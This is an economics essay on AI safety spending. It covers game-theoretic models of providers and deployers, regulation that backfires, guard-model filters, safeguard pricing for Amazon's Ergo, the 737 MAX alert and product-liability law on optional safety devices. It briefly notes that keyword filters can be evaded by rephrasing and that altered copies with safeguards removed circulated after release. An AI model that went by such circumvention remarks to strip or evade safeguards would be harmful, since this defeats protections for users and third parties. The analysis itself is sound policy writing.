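*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, models one provider and several competing deployers. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

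The firms move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples a firm collects. The provider has n examples (one of which stands for the safety the model starts with), and a deployer adds k of its own. The deployer's examples come from its own line of business, so they help it more than the provider's general ones. The provider's n examples are worth only n^ρ of the deployer's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 400 examples from the provider help the deployer as much as 20 of its own.

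For each unit a deployer sells, accidents that more training could prevent cost it b / (k + n^ρ)^β. The first examples therefore help a lot and later ones help less. Each of the deployer's examples costs λ, and it keeps adding them until the next one would cost more than it saves. The total at which it stops is

k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is the amount by which a deployer's profit falls when its cost per unit rises. The deployer's rule is then

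k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The deployer works out how much safety training it wants in total, subtracts what the provider has supplied and does the rest itself. If the provider has already supplied enough, the deployer adds none.

Suppose k_m is 30 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider has 400 examples, the deployer adds 10. If the provider has 625, the deployer adds 5, and if the provider has 900, the deployer adds none. The effective total is 30 each time (20 + 10, 25 + 5 and 30 + 0), so the provider's additional work saves the deployer money without making the chatbot safer. The chatbot gets safer only if the provider has more than 900 examples.

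In the same way, a retailer may skip a filter because the model already seems safe enough.

Competition makes deployers do more safety training than would maximise the combined profit of the provider and all the deployers. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, even though its rivals lose it.

The difference can be large. Suppose five deployers have similar products (0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and β is 1. Under Tsoy's formulas, if the deployers choose a total of 30, a total of about 16 would maximize industry profit. If we also count the benefit to consumers as buyers, the best total is about 28, still less than the deployers choose.

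However, these figures leave out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. If accidents harm consumers as much as they harm the deployers, and enough training could prevent all of the harm to consumers, the best total would be about 37, and the five deployers would be doing too little. Losses to outsiders, such as the victims of a scam, would also raise that total.

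Competition also does not prevent a harm that costs the deployer nothing. In that case b is zero, so k_m is zero too, and no deployer does any training to prevent the harm.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which competition has the opposite effect, because firms sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. Both results could be right, since safety helps Tsoy's deployers compete by lowering their costs but can slow a firm down in a race to release new products.

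### How much of the benefit the provider collects

In the main version of Tsoy's game, accidents cost the provider nothing. It trains its model for safety only because deployers will pay more for a model that saves them money. The provider and deployer divide this saving according to their bargaining power. If they have equal power, the provider gets at most 50 cents for each dollar it saves a deployer.

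Suppose the provider can collect examples for 1 each, while the five deployers pay 10 for each of theirs, and ρ is again 0.5. As long as the deployers are still doing some training themselves, the provider's n examples save each of them 10√n, or 50√n in total. If the provider collects a share s of this saving, it makes

s × 50√n − n

which is highest when √n = 25s. A provider that kept the whole saving would collect 625 examples. A provider that keeps half collects only about 156.

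The provider's share also depends on how the deployers pay. With a subscription, a deployer covers the cost of running the model and pays a fixed sum on top, so it loses one dollar for each dollar of profit the provider gains. A fee per token raises the deployer's cost for every unit it sells, so it sells less and its rivals sell more. With the five deployers above, each dollar the provider gains from token fees costs the deployer about $1.41.

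Token fees are therefore a wasteful way to pay the provider, and the two firms agree on a lower fee. The provider then receives about 35 cents for each dollar it saves a deployer, and it does less training.

| Arrangement | Provider's share of the saving | Provider's examples | Examples added by each deployer | Industry's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per token | 35% | 79 | 21 | about 1,130 |
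| Subscription | 50% | 156 | 17.5 | about 1,030 |
| Provider keeps the whole saving | 100% | 625 | 5 | about 870 |

The product is equally safe in every row, because the deployers always bring the total up to 30. But with token fees the industry spends about 260 more than it needs to, since five deployers each pay for training that the provider could have done once.

The provider's low share does more damage when deployers wouldn't do any safety training themselves. A small retailer with no machine-learning staff would find it very expensive to produce its own training examples, so its k_m would be low. The safety of its chatbot would then depend on the provider's safety work, and the provider would do less of it under token fees, the usual way to charge for hosted models.

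More competition between providers might not help much. Tsoy sketches an extension in which rival providers push fees down but don't change how much safety training anyone does. A rival's offer gives the deployer a better alternative, but each additional training example still raises the fee by as much as before. This assumes that switching is difficult enough for providers to keep some profit.

### An argument for charging separately

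If the provider does too little because it isn't fully paid, a separate price for safety could be part of the solution. In the subscription scenario, increasing the number of examples from 156 to 625 would cost the provider about 469 and save each deployer 125, or 625 in total. Ordinary bargaining would raise the provider's fees by only half of the total savings, about 312, which is less than its added cost, so the provider doesn't do the work.

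If the provider instead sold the more thoroughly trained model as an upgrade for 100, all five deployers would buy it, because it would save each of them 125. The provider would collect 500 and make a profit of about 31, and each deployer would be 25 better off.

Deployers will pay for the upgrade only if the provider can withhold it from those that don't. No deployer would spend 469 on training that saves it 125, and each would prefer to let the other four pay. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, in which the deployers together would be willing to pay for more training, but the usual bargaining over fees doesn't get them to.

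The price also has to hold after the training. If the deployers can haggle then, they'll go back to splitting the saving, and a provider that expects this won't do the training. A published price that applies to everyone is harder to haggle over than a private contract.

But withholding a safeguard can also leave some products without it. Tsoy's deployers all buy at a price of 100 because they are all alike, whereas the hundred customers differed and 70 of them went without. A separate price can thus pay for safety work that a provider would otherwise skip, but it can also keep the results from customers who don't value them much.

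A deployer's reason to pay for safety work depends on what the provider would have done anyway. That reason is fairly weak for basic refusals, which providers already include in the price of the model. It is stronger for specialised work that only some deployers need, such as training a model to avoid giving bad advice about travel contracts.

A subsidy could also pay for the missing safety work without withholding it from anyone. Tsoy suggests that a government could pay part of the provider's costs and recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

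### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider and a deployer that share a product's revenue. The government first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The provider then builds the model, and the deployer can make it safer before selling it. Customers pay more for a safer product.

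An early version of the paper includes a simpler game in which the firms choose only safety, rather than both safety and performance as in the full game. The provider brings safety to a level x, and the deployer brings it to a final level y. The product earns r × y. The provider's work costs c0 × x² and the deployer's costs c1 × (y − x)², so each additional unit of safety costs a firm more than its last.

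Suppose r is 2, c0 and c1 are both 0.5, and the firms split the revenue equally. Then

provider's profit = y − 0.5x²

deployer's profit = y − 0.5(y − x)²

We solve the deployer's choice first because it moves last. Each unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue, but each unit it adds costs more than the one before, so it stops after adding 1. The provider knows this, so it expects a profit of x + 1 − 0.5x², which is highest when x is 1. Total safety is therefore 2, and each firm earns 1.5.

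Now suppose the government requires the deployer's product to reach 1.6. The rule may do harm even though the product is already at 2, because if the provider now does nothing, the deployer will do all the work to reach 1.6 rather than give up the product. That work costs the deployer 1.28, and it receives 1.6 in revenue, so it still makes 0.32.

The provider also receives 1.6 and has spent nothing. This is more than the 1.5 it earned before, so it stops doing safety work, and the final safety level falls from 2 to 1.6. Without the rule, the provider would have lost by doing this, because the deployer would have stopped at 1 and the provider would have earned only 1.

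With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the provider earns more by continuing to do its part. With a floor between 2 and 8, the deployer would lose money if the provider did nothing, so the provider does just enough to keep the deployer in business. Safety rises to the required level, but the deployer makes no profit. Above 8, the firms could not make the product without one of them losing money.

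This example fixes the provider's share at half. In the paper, Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the share after they learn about the rule but before either does any work. They tried three standard ways of settling the bargain in 49,686 simulated games and found floors that lowered safety under all three.

The problem is smaller when the provider gets less of the revenue, because it does less safety work to begin with and so has less to withdraw. If its share were a quarter, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would lower safety in this example.

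Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the full game, if both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak minimum safety requirement on the deployer will lower safety. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the work, as they do here.

Holding the people who use AI liable can also have awkward effects. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who may be liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. This liability affects how the AI firm designs the tool. The doctor may use the tool too much when liability is low or high, and too little when it is moderate.

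### Rules for both firms

The same example gives quite different results when the provider has to meet a floor too.

| Rule | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Deployer must reach 4 | 1.17 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Provider must reach 2 and deployer must reach 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

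With floors of 2 and 4, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than it would without a rule. Laufer and colleagues get the same proportions in their own example, where safety rises from 0.5 to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4.

The firms need a rule, even though it makes them do something that benefits both, because it lets each rely on the other to do its part. If they only promised each other to reach 2 and 4, the deployer could stop at 3 once the provider had reached 2, and earn 2.5 instead of the 2 it would earn by continuing to 4. That would leave the provider with 1, so it wouldn't go to 2 in the first place.

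Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason AI firms sometimes ask for regulation. The University of Chicago researchers similarly argue that rivals may want common rules so that none has to cut back on safety to keep up.

A separate price could have part of the same effect. If the provider raised its safety effort from 1 to 2, it would lose 0.5 and the deployer would gain 1. The deployer could therefore pay the provider 0.75 for the extra work. Each firm would be 0.25 better off, and safety would rise from 2 to 3 without any rule. The deployer would need some way to check that the provider had done the work.

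### Why only one of the games backfires

In Tsoy's game, a minimum safety requirement for deployers never lowers safety. It changes nothing if it is at or below the level they would choose anyway, but a higher requirement raises safety, and the provider still does at least as much for safety as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not modeling competition between deployers or the bargaining process directly. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before the provider does any work. The provider then gets nothing for saving the deployer money, so it has no reason to do work it could leave to the deployer. In Tsoy's game, the firms agree on a fee after the provider has trained the model, and a deployer that still has a lot of work to do will pay less.

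We can test this by changing the timing in the earlier example. Suppose the firms wait until the provider has done its work and then agree on a fixed fee that splits the gain equally. The provider again brings safety to 1. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 2, for a total of 3. The provider receives a fee of 2 and makes 1.5 after costs.

If the government sets a minimum safety level of 2.9, a provider that does nothing to improve safety would leave the deployer with so much work that the fee would fall to about 0.80. The provider is better off continuing as before, so safety stays at 3.

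Large customers that negotiate their own contracts are probably closer to Tsoy's game, since they can demand a lower price for a model that needs more work. A small retailer has to accept the published price per token. If a law made the retailer add a filter, the provider would have little reason to care about the retailer's expense unless the retailer left or used the model less. The game with a fixed share describes this situation better, although the provider can change its prices with its next model.

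The papers also differ about rules for providers. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, the deployer adds the same amount of safety however safe the model already is, so making the provider do more makes the product safer. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total level of safety, so they do less when the provider does more. In that case, a moderate rule for providers saves the industry money but doesn't improve safety unless the deployers have already stopped doing safety work. Neither paper uses data on real firms, so we don't know how much real deployers cut back.

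### Liability, outsiders and a missing price

Tsoy also considers what would happen if a government moved part of the deployers' liability to the provider. If total liability stayed the same, neither safety nor profits would change, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost.

This conflicts with a principle from the economics of accident law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that faces none of the losses is likely to do too little. In Tsoy's game, bargaining solves this problem by passing costs from one firm to the other. The accident-law principle seems a safer guide for small retailers because they can't negotiate.

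Both games are also less suited to harm to outsiders, such as scam victims, because the firms in them do safety work either to avoid fines and reputational damage or to earn more from the product. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become predictably rarer with more training.

Some of the other assumptions are generous too. Tsoy assumes that governments can enforce their rules perfectly and that no deployer can use AI to drive its rivals out of business. Laufer and colleagues mostly study a single deployer and leave competition between deployers to future work. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that their model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes.

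Neither game has a guardrail with its own price, which is the most important omission for the question of paid add-ons. The provider charges for the model and its safety together, and the deployer can't buy a filter from anyone else. The games can explain why a provider does too little safety work, but not why it would sell that work as an extra.

The example with a floor of 1.6 suggests that charging separately for safety could matter a great deal. With that floor, the provider does no safety work and the deployer makes 0.32. Suppose the provider offers to bring the model to 2 for an additional fee. The deployer would make 2.5 before paying the fee, so it would be willing to pay up to 2.18. Without the floor, it would pay at most 1, because the provider would have included some safety work in the basic model anyway.

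A weak rule that applied only to deployers could therefore encourage a provider to take safety out of its basic model and sell it as an extra. Other companies' filters would limit how much the provider could charge, since a deployer might meet the rule's minimum requirements more cheaply with one of those.

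## Open-weight models and separately supplied safeguards

A developer that lets people download a model loses most of its ways to sell safeguards. It can't count the messages downloaded copies handle, so it can't charge for checking them. It also can't keep a filter switched on or watch for misuse, and users can weaken the model's trained refusals. Anyone else can supply a filter, and several large developers give theirs away.

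### How a guard model judges a message

A guard model is a language model trained to judge text rather than to hold a conversation. Meta's open-weight Llama Guard, which Cloudflare uses in its gateway, is one of the best known. Other open-weight guard models include IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models.

Usually, the deployer's software gives the guard model a message and a numbered list of harms. The guard model outputs a very short verdict that the message is either safe or unsafe, with the numbers of the relevant harms if it is unsafe. The deployer's software then determines what happens to the message, because the guard model doesn't block anything itself.

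In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao gives the example of a user who asks an OpenAI model, through Cloudflare's gateway, how to steal company data without getting caught. The gateway first sends the question to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which marks it as unsafe under category S2, non-violent crimes. Because the customer has chosen to block that category, the gateway returns an error, and OpenAI never receives the question or charges for it. If the customer had chosen only to flag the category, the gateway would have logged the question and sent it to OpenAI. When a question passes, the gateway can run the same check on the answer.

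The other guard models vary this design. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer replaces the standard list with its own written policy, so a long policy makes the model expensive to run. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", that a deployer can treat as safe or unsafe depending on how strict it wants to be. One version also classifies an answer while the main model is still generating it, which could reduce the delay that Cloudflare's checks cause.

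Liao points out that blocking a harmful prompt saves the cost of answering it. With the error rates in the earlier example, a filter would cut the model bill for the retailer's chatbot by only about 1%, mostly by turning away shoppers who had done nothing wrong.

It is hard for a retailer to find out whether a free guard model is as accurate as a paid filter. Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the maker of the Firefox browser, publishes software called any-guardrail that connects a deployer to different filters. Its page on Amazon's filter, *Bedrock Guardrails*, has a space for benchmark results that is still empty. The page repeats Amazon's figure of up to 99% accuracy for Automated Reasoning checks, a premium feature that tests an answer against formal rules drawn from the deployer's documents. But that figure applies only to detecting false statements in content the rules address, not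 to detecting scams or threats.

The retailer could run its own test, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose one filter catches 90% of harmful messages and another catches 93%. On 200 harmful messages, they would catch about 180 and 186, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the retailer would have to look through about 200,000 of its own messages, or more than eight days of traffic, to find those 200. A firm that runs a filter for thousands of customers can gather this data far more easily.

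### Filters that fit any model

Picker argued that a company can sell razors cheaply only if its customers are loyal or rivals cannot sell the blades. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software makes it easier for rivals to sell the blades, which here are filters. It returns results in the same form whichever filter the deployer picks, including a plain yes or no on whether the text is acceptable. In principle, a retailer could replace Amazon's filter with another by changing a few lines of code.

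A retailer that switches from Amazon's filter to another would have to recreate the unwanted topics, word lists and thresholds it set up in its AWS account. The scores also mean different things. Amazon's filter reports only whether it intervened, which any-guardrail converts to a score of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, while some other filters give a probability in between. A retailer that had set its software to block anything above 0.8 would need to reconsider that threshold when it switched.

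Amazon has also loosened the tie between its models and its safeguards. AWS sells its filters for use with other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's Gemini, even when those models run outside AWS. If AWS can sell a filter to a Gemini customer, it doesn't need to sell its own model at a loss to win that sale.

Free guard models limit what AWS can charge, but less so for small customers. Switching the retailer's chatbot from AWS's two filters to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model would save about $500 a month. If writing a policy, connecting the model and testing it took $3,000 in staff time, the retailer would recover that in six months. A company with a hundred such chatbots and one policy for all of them would recover it in two days.

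So AWS can probably keep charging small firms for convenience, while large firms have good reason to leave or ask for a discount. It is hard to build a razor-and-blades business on this margin, because the customers who would bring in the most filter revenue can most easily go elsewhere.

### Why a free filter can still be missing

A free guard model still takes computing power and staff time to run. Competition from free guard models might push the price of a safeguard down to its running cost, but that would mainly save money for the 30 of the hundred customers who were already buying.

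Setup work can put off customers who would pay the running cost. Suppose the other 70 would each pay up to 1.50 for a filter that costs 1 to run, but each customer must also spend 2 on finding, connecting and testing it. The total of 3 is too much for the 70, though the 30 who would pay up to 5 still go ahead. If the host instead did the setup once for everybody, at a total cost of 10, it could cover its costs by charging all 100 customers 1.10 each, which all of them would be willing to pay. When the host leaves setup to its customers, 70 of them go without a filter they would have paid to run, even though the guard model itself is free.

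Who runs the model is becoming more important as open-weight models spread. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the models' share of traffic through a gateway run by Databricks, a data software company, rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. A firm can filter gateway traffic fairly easily, because one filter covers all its models. But Presidio, a technology services firm, is giving about 50 of its engineers more powerful laptops to run smaller models themselves. A model on a laptop has no host, so somebody would have to install a filter on every machine.

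### One model under two names

The hosting service Phoeniqs has removed almost all of the cost and effort of adding a filter. Its *Access Models with Guardrails* explains that customers can call each active model by two names. For example, they can use the ordinary name for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to get the model alone, or add "-GRC" (for governance, risk and compliance) to run it behind a filter. Both options have the same price, and customers can choose between them for each request.

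Even so, a customer who uses the ordinary name gets no filter. The filter is free, so a wish to charge for it can't explain this default, as with Google's adjustable filters. Phoeniqs's stated reason is that some customers need to see how the model behaves by itself. In its example, a company's support team uses the filtered version to draft replies to customers, while its engineers test the unfiltered version in a sandbox.

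The filter is a basic one that looks for keywords and patterns. It adds less than a millisecond to each request and must cost very little to run. Phoeniqs tells customers that the gateway keeps the model from producing harmful content, but the checks it describes run only on the request, so they wouldn't stop a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. A keyword filter is also easier to get around by rephrasing than a guard model that takes account of the whole sentence.

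The filter could also make the model less useful to the retailer. It blocks any request that contains a payment card number, which seems sensible, but it also replaces email addresses, phone numbers, and customer and invoice numbers with placeholders. A shopper who asked about a late delivery and gave an invoice number might get no help, because the number would never reach the model. A retailer that noticed this would probably go back to the unfiltered name.

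With two model names, unlike with a setting in an account, anyone who reviews the retailer's software can tell from the name whether the filter is on. Phoeniqs could also make the filter the default without changing any prices, by giving the filtered version the ordinary name and making engineers ask for the unfiltered one.

### What ships with Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, a large model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. Anyone can download it for free, or use it on Bedrock for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Because Amazon also sells filters, Ergo seems to fit razor-and-blades pricing better than any other model discussed so far.

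The timing adds to that impression. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that AWS announced two new checks for assistants and agents on 29 November, two days before Ergo. Both use earlier parts of a conversation, so they may catch an attack spread over several messages. One can examine an action before an agent takes it, and the deployer's software can then stop it, ask the user to confirm it or just record it. AWS gave no figures on how well either check works, and only customers admitted to the preview can use them.

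The standard instructions on Amazon's download page for Ergo show how to load and query the model without a filter. According to Millward, AWS tells customers who download or modify Ergo that they are responsible for testing and safeguarding it.

According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model's licence terms, anyone who uses Ergo for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must arrange human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it. Amazon also warns that it hasn't designed or tested Ergo for uses that EU law treats as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. The licence forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, but the day after the release, KIberblick found altered versions without them already circulating.

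These terms put the cost of safeguards on the deployer, and Amazon cannot see whether whoever runs a downloaded copy complies with them. They do little to stop a careless firm and nothing to stop a criminal, though they might matter after an accident, when someone asks who was supposed to be supervising the model.

A customer who rents Ergo on Bedrock doesn't get a filter by default either, though renting makes one easier to add. For the retailer's chatbot, Ergo would cost about $1.18 an hour, and the two filters would add $0.90, or 77%.

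The filter is even more expensive relative to the model for agents, which reread the same text many times. According to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), Bedrock charges as little as $0.03 per million tokens when Ergo reuses text, a twentieth of the price of Amazon's content filter. A deployer that filtered everything an agent reread could therefore spend more on the filter than on the agent, though most would presumably filter only new text.

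A firm that has downloaded Ergo could also buy Amazon's filter, which works with any model, but it would then have to send its messages to Amazon. In *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta writes that businesses accept a less capable model mainly to keep data on their own servers. Those businesses would want a guard model on their own hardware, where Amazon would earn nothing from it. Adding one would take little extra computing, because Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, about seven times as many as the version of Llama Guard that Cloudflare runs.

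Few small firms will be in this position, because Ergo needs a server that costs $400,000 to $500,000. Over three years, a $450,000 server costs about $17 an hour before electricity, roughly 15 times what the retailer would pay to use Ergo on Bedrock. Gupta also cites a test in which running the model privately cost about twice the Bedrock price. The retailer would almost certainly rent, so its chatbot's filter would depend on the host's default.

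Amazon's main way to profit from Ergo is to sell the computing the model needs. Fried (2026) observes in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. This fits the razor-and-blades idea fairly well if the model is the razor and computing is the blade. Unlike a filter, computing is necessary to use the model.

Other companies also sell access to Ergo. By 3 December, ModelIndex.ai listed six besides Amazon, one of which charged 10% less than Amazon. But under the licence, a company that hosts Ergo for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of affiliated firms, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Microsoft and Google are far above that limit, so they can't sell access to Ergo unless Amazon agrees. The rule is a little like Gillette's patents, but it protects Amazon's sales of computing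 rather than filters.

Amazon is also using its own chips to attract customers. A version called Ergo Turbo, now in limited preview, can write up to 2,200 tokens a second. At that speed, it would finish the retailer's typical 375-token answer in less than a fifth of a second, and a filter as slow as Cloudflare's would take about three times as long. A customer who chose Turbo for its speed would have one more reason to leave the filter off.

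### Who earns from separate safeguards

With many open-weight models, one company trains the model and another sells the safeguard. AWS rents out Google's Gemma and sells a filter to go with it. Google gets no revenue from the filter, so it can't profit from AWS's filter by making Gemma less safe. AWS would benefit if customers thought Gemma needed a filter. It didn't train the model, but it does control whether the filter is on by default in Bedrock.

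That control covers a growing range of models. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* describes one expansion that brought the service to nearly 100, with additions from Google, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and several Chinese developers. AWS can sell the same filters for all these models, so turning one on by default would probably protect more people than any one of those developers could by improving its own model's refusals.

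Companies can also earn money from safeguards for models they didn't train. Meta gives Llama Guard away, and Cloudflare charges for the computing needed to run it. Liao argues for the product on the grounds that built-in safeguards vary between developers, so a firm that uses several models needs one filter that treats them all alike. This is a sales argument, but a reasonable one for a retailer that might switch from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemma to save money. In September 2026, the consultancy Deloitte started a practice to help clients build on open-weight models, with control over data and security among its selling points.

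Customers seem to want some of these products. Herrera (2026) notes in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that Amazon prominently featured tools for governing and securing agents at the conference where it launched Ergo, and that customers had been looking for them. But these tools partly protect the firm that buys them, so their popularity is weaker evidence of demand for filters that protect people outside the firm.

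Releasing a model openly may also weaken the developer's reason to make it safe. In Tsoy's game with subscriptions, the provider kept half of what its training saved the deployers and collected 156 training examples. Suppose half of all use moves to downloaded copies, which bring the provider no fees. The provider then keeps only a quarter of the total saving, and its best choice drops to about 39 examples. Each deployer would have to add about 24 examples of its own instead of 17.5 to reach the same level of safety, and a small retailer might add none.

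Under the same formula, a profit-maximizing developer would do no safety training if nobody paid it. Developers of free models do train them to refuse harmful requests, so they must have other reasons. Amazon's is probably its reputation. Fried quotes one of its executives describing Ergo as an open model from a "trusted, U.S. based organization", for customers who worry about Chinese models. A company that markets a model on its own trustworthiness has a lot to lose if the model becomes known for helping criminals, even if they used a copy the company no longer controlled.

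## Optional safety equipment and liability for leaving it off

Aircraft makers also sell some equipment as an option. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this practice left most airlines without a working alert that Boeing had meant to give all of them. American courts have disagreed for more than fifty years about who pays when a product without an optional safety device injures someone. Their decisions, mostly in cases about machinery and vehicles, suggest how they might treat an AI filter that a deployer declined.

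### The alert on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings lose lift. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots' display should show an "AOA Disagree" alert, which suggests that at least one sensor is wrong.

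Boeing had included the alert as standard on new 737s since 2006. It also sold a separate, optional dial that showed the angle itself. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

The US House Transportation Committee investigated the aircraft and traced how the alert came to depend on the dial. Boeing first told its software supplier, now Collins Aerospace, to link the two, then told it not to in November 2014. In 2015, Boeing noticed that the alert could appear when a sensor was giving no valid data. Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert. Boeing tested and accepted the change, apparently without realising that the alert would no longer work on aircraft without the dial.

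Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided to put off the repair until 2020, wrote a notice to airlines but never sent it, and kept delivering aircraft. By late October 2018, about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft in service had an alert that didn't work, although the pilots' manuals described it as working. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told Reuters that Boeing took 13 months to inform the agency, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

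A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases, bad data from an angle-of-attack sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The alert that warned pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional dial, and neither airline had.

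MCAS pushed the nose down because Boeing had designed it to rely on a single sensor, not because the alert was missing. But a working alert might have helped people find the fault. The committee counts the missing alert as one of three missed opportunities to discover the bad sensor before the Lion Air flight, because the crew of an earlier flight could have seen the alert and reported it. Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air pilots less aware of their situation.

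In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing described the alert and the dial as supplementary information that nobody had ever considered a safety feature on commercial jets. An FAA review board agreed in February 2019 that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. But the FAA also told the committee that Boeing had to supply a working alert on every MAX because the alert was part of the design the agency had approved.

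In *737 MAX Updates*, Boeing's chief executive, Muilenburg (2019), promised that every new MAX would have a working alert, while the dial would stay optional. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) then required existing aircraft to have a working alert before returning to service. It also required new flight-control software that compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The software probably protects passengers more than the alert does, because it works even if the pilots miss the alert.

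There is no sign that Boeing disabled the alert to sell more dials. Doing so could hardly have won sales, because airlines didn't know the alert needed the dial to work. The case shows a more ordinary risk of selling options. Each option creates another version of the product, and a safeguard that works in the full version may fail in the cheapest one. Microsoft's default filter has a similar gap because it doesn't cover every way of reaching a model.

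### When the buyer goes without a safety device

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product's design can make it defective, and an injured person may argue that the design should have included a safety device.

In 1966, John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high-school student, was working nights at a factory in New Jersey, placing metal discs by hand in a punch press. He pressed the foot pedal while reaching in to straighten a disc, and the machine crushed his right hand. The manufacturer, Havir, had supplied the press without a device to keep hands away from the ram. Trade custom was for buyers to add their own, but an engineer testified that they "almost never" did.

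Proctor (1972) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* that a manufacturer should not leave safety devices to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser" when it could feasibly install them itself. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the press was defective. A state law had required the factory's owner to guard the machine, but this did not automatically excuse Havir. Havir also could not blame Bexiga for having his hand in the press, because that was the mistake a safety device should have guarded against.

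The court thought Havir could reasonably leave gates and guardrails to the buyer, because they had to suit the particular job. But Havir could have fitted two buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the machine, and these seemed to suit every normal use. We can divide AI safeguards in a similar way. Almost any product could use a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions, while the right filter for unwanted topics depends on what the deployer's product is for.

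New York's Court of Appeals took a different approach in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A reversing school bus had hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded when the bus reversed, but the employer had declined it. The employer's president, who had worked there for over 30 years, said that the alarm "screams" and that neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to sound the horn instead.

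The court refused to let Scarangella argue to a jury that the bus was defective without the alarm. It held that a product isn't defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
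3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for its own intended use.

The bus manufacturer had offered a safety device that the buyer refused, while Havir had offered none. But some states apply the New Jersey rule even to devices that the buyer declined. *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, a survey by the law firm FBT Gibbons, puts Minnesota and Alabama in this group. It lists Iowa, Missouri and Indiana as following New York's approach, though Iowa does so only if the product has several uses and the device would interfere with some of them. Other states, such as Michigan, weigh the risks and costs case by case. The firm wrote the survey for lawyers who defend manufacturers and calls the New Jersey rule outdated.

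There are reasonable arguments for letting buyers choose. Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business*, points out that extra safety features can make a product less useful or too expensive for some people, and that the law respects people's freedom to take risks. These arguments are strongest when the buyer is the one at risk.

### How New York has applied the conditions

The second condition was not met in a case about a loading dock. Samuel Passante was standing on a ramp between a warehouse and a truck when the truck drove off and he fell. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks in place. Even the cheapest version would have raised the price of the ramp by more than half.

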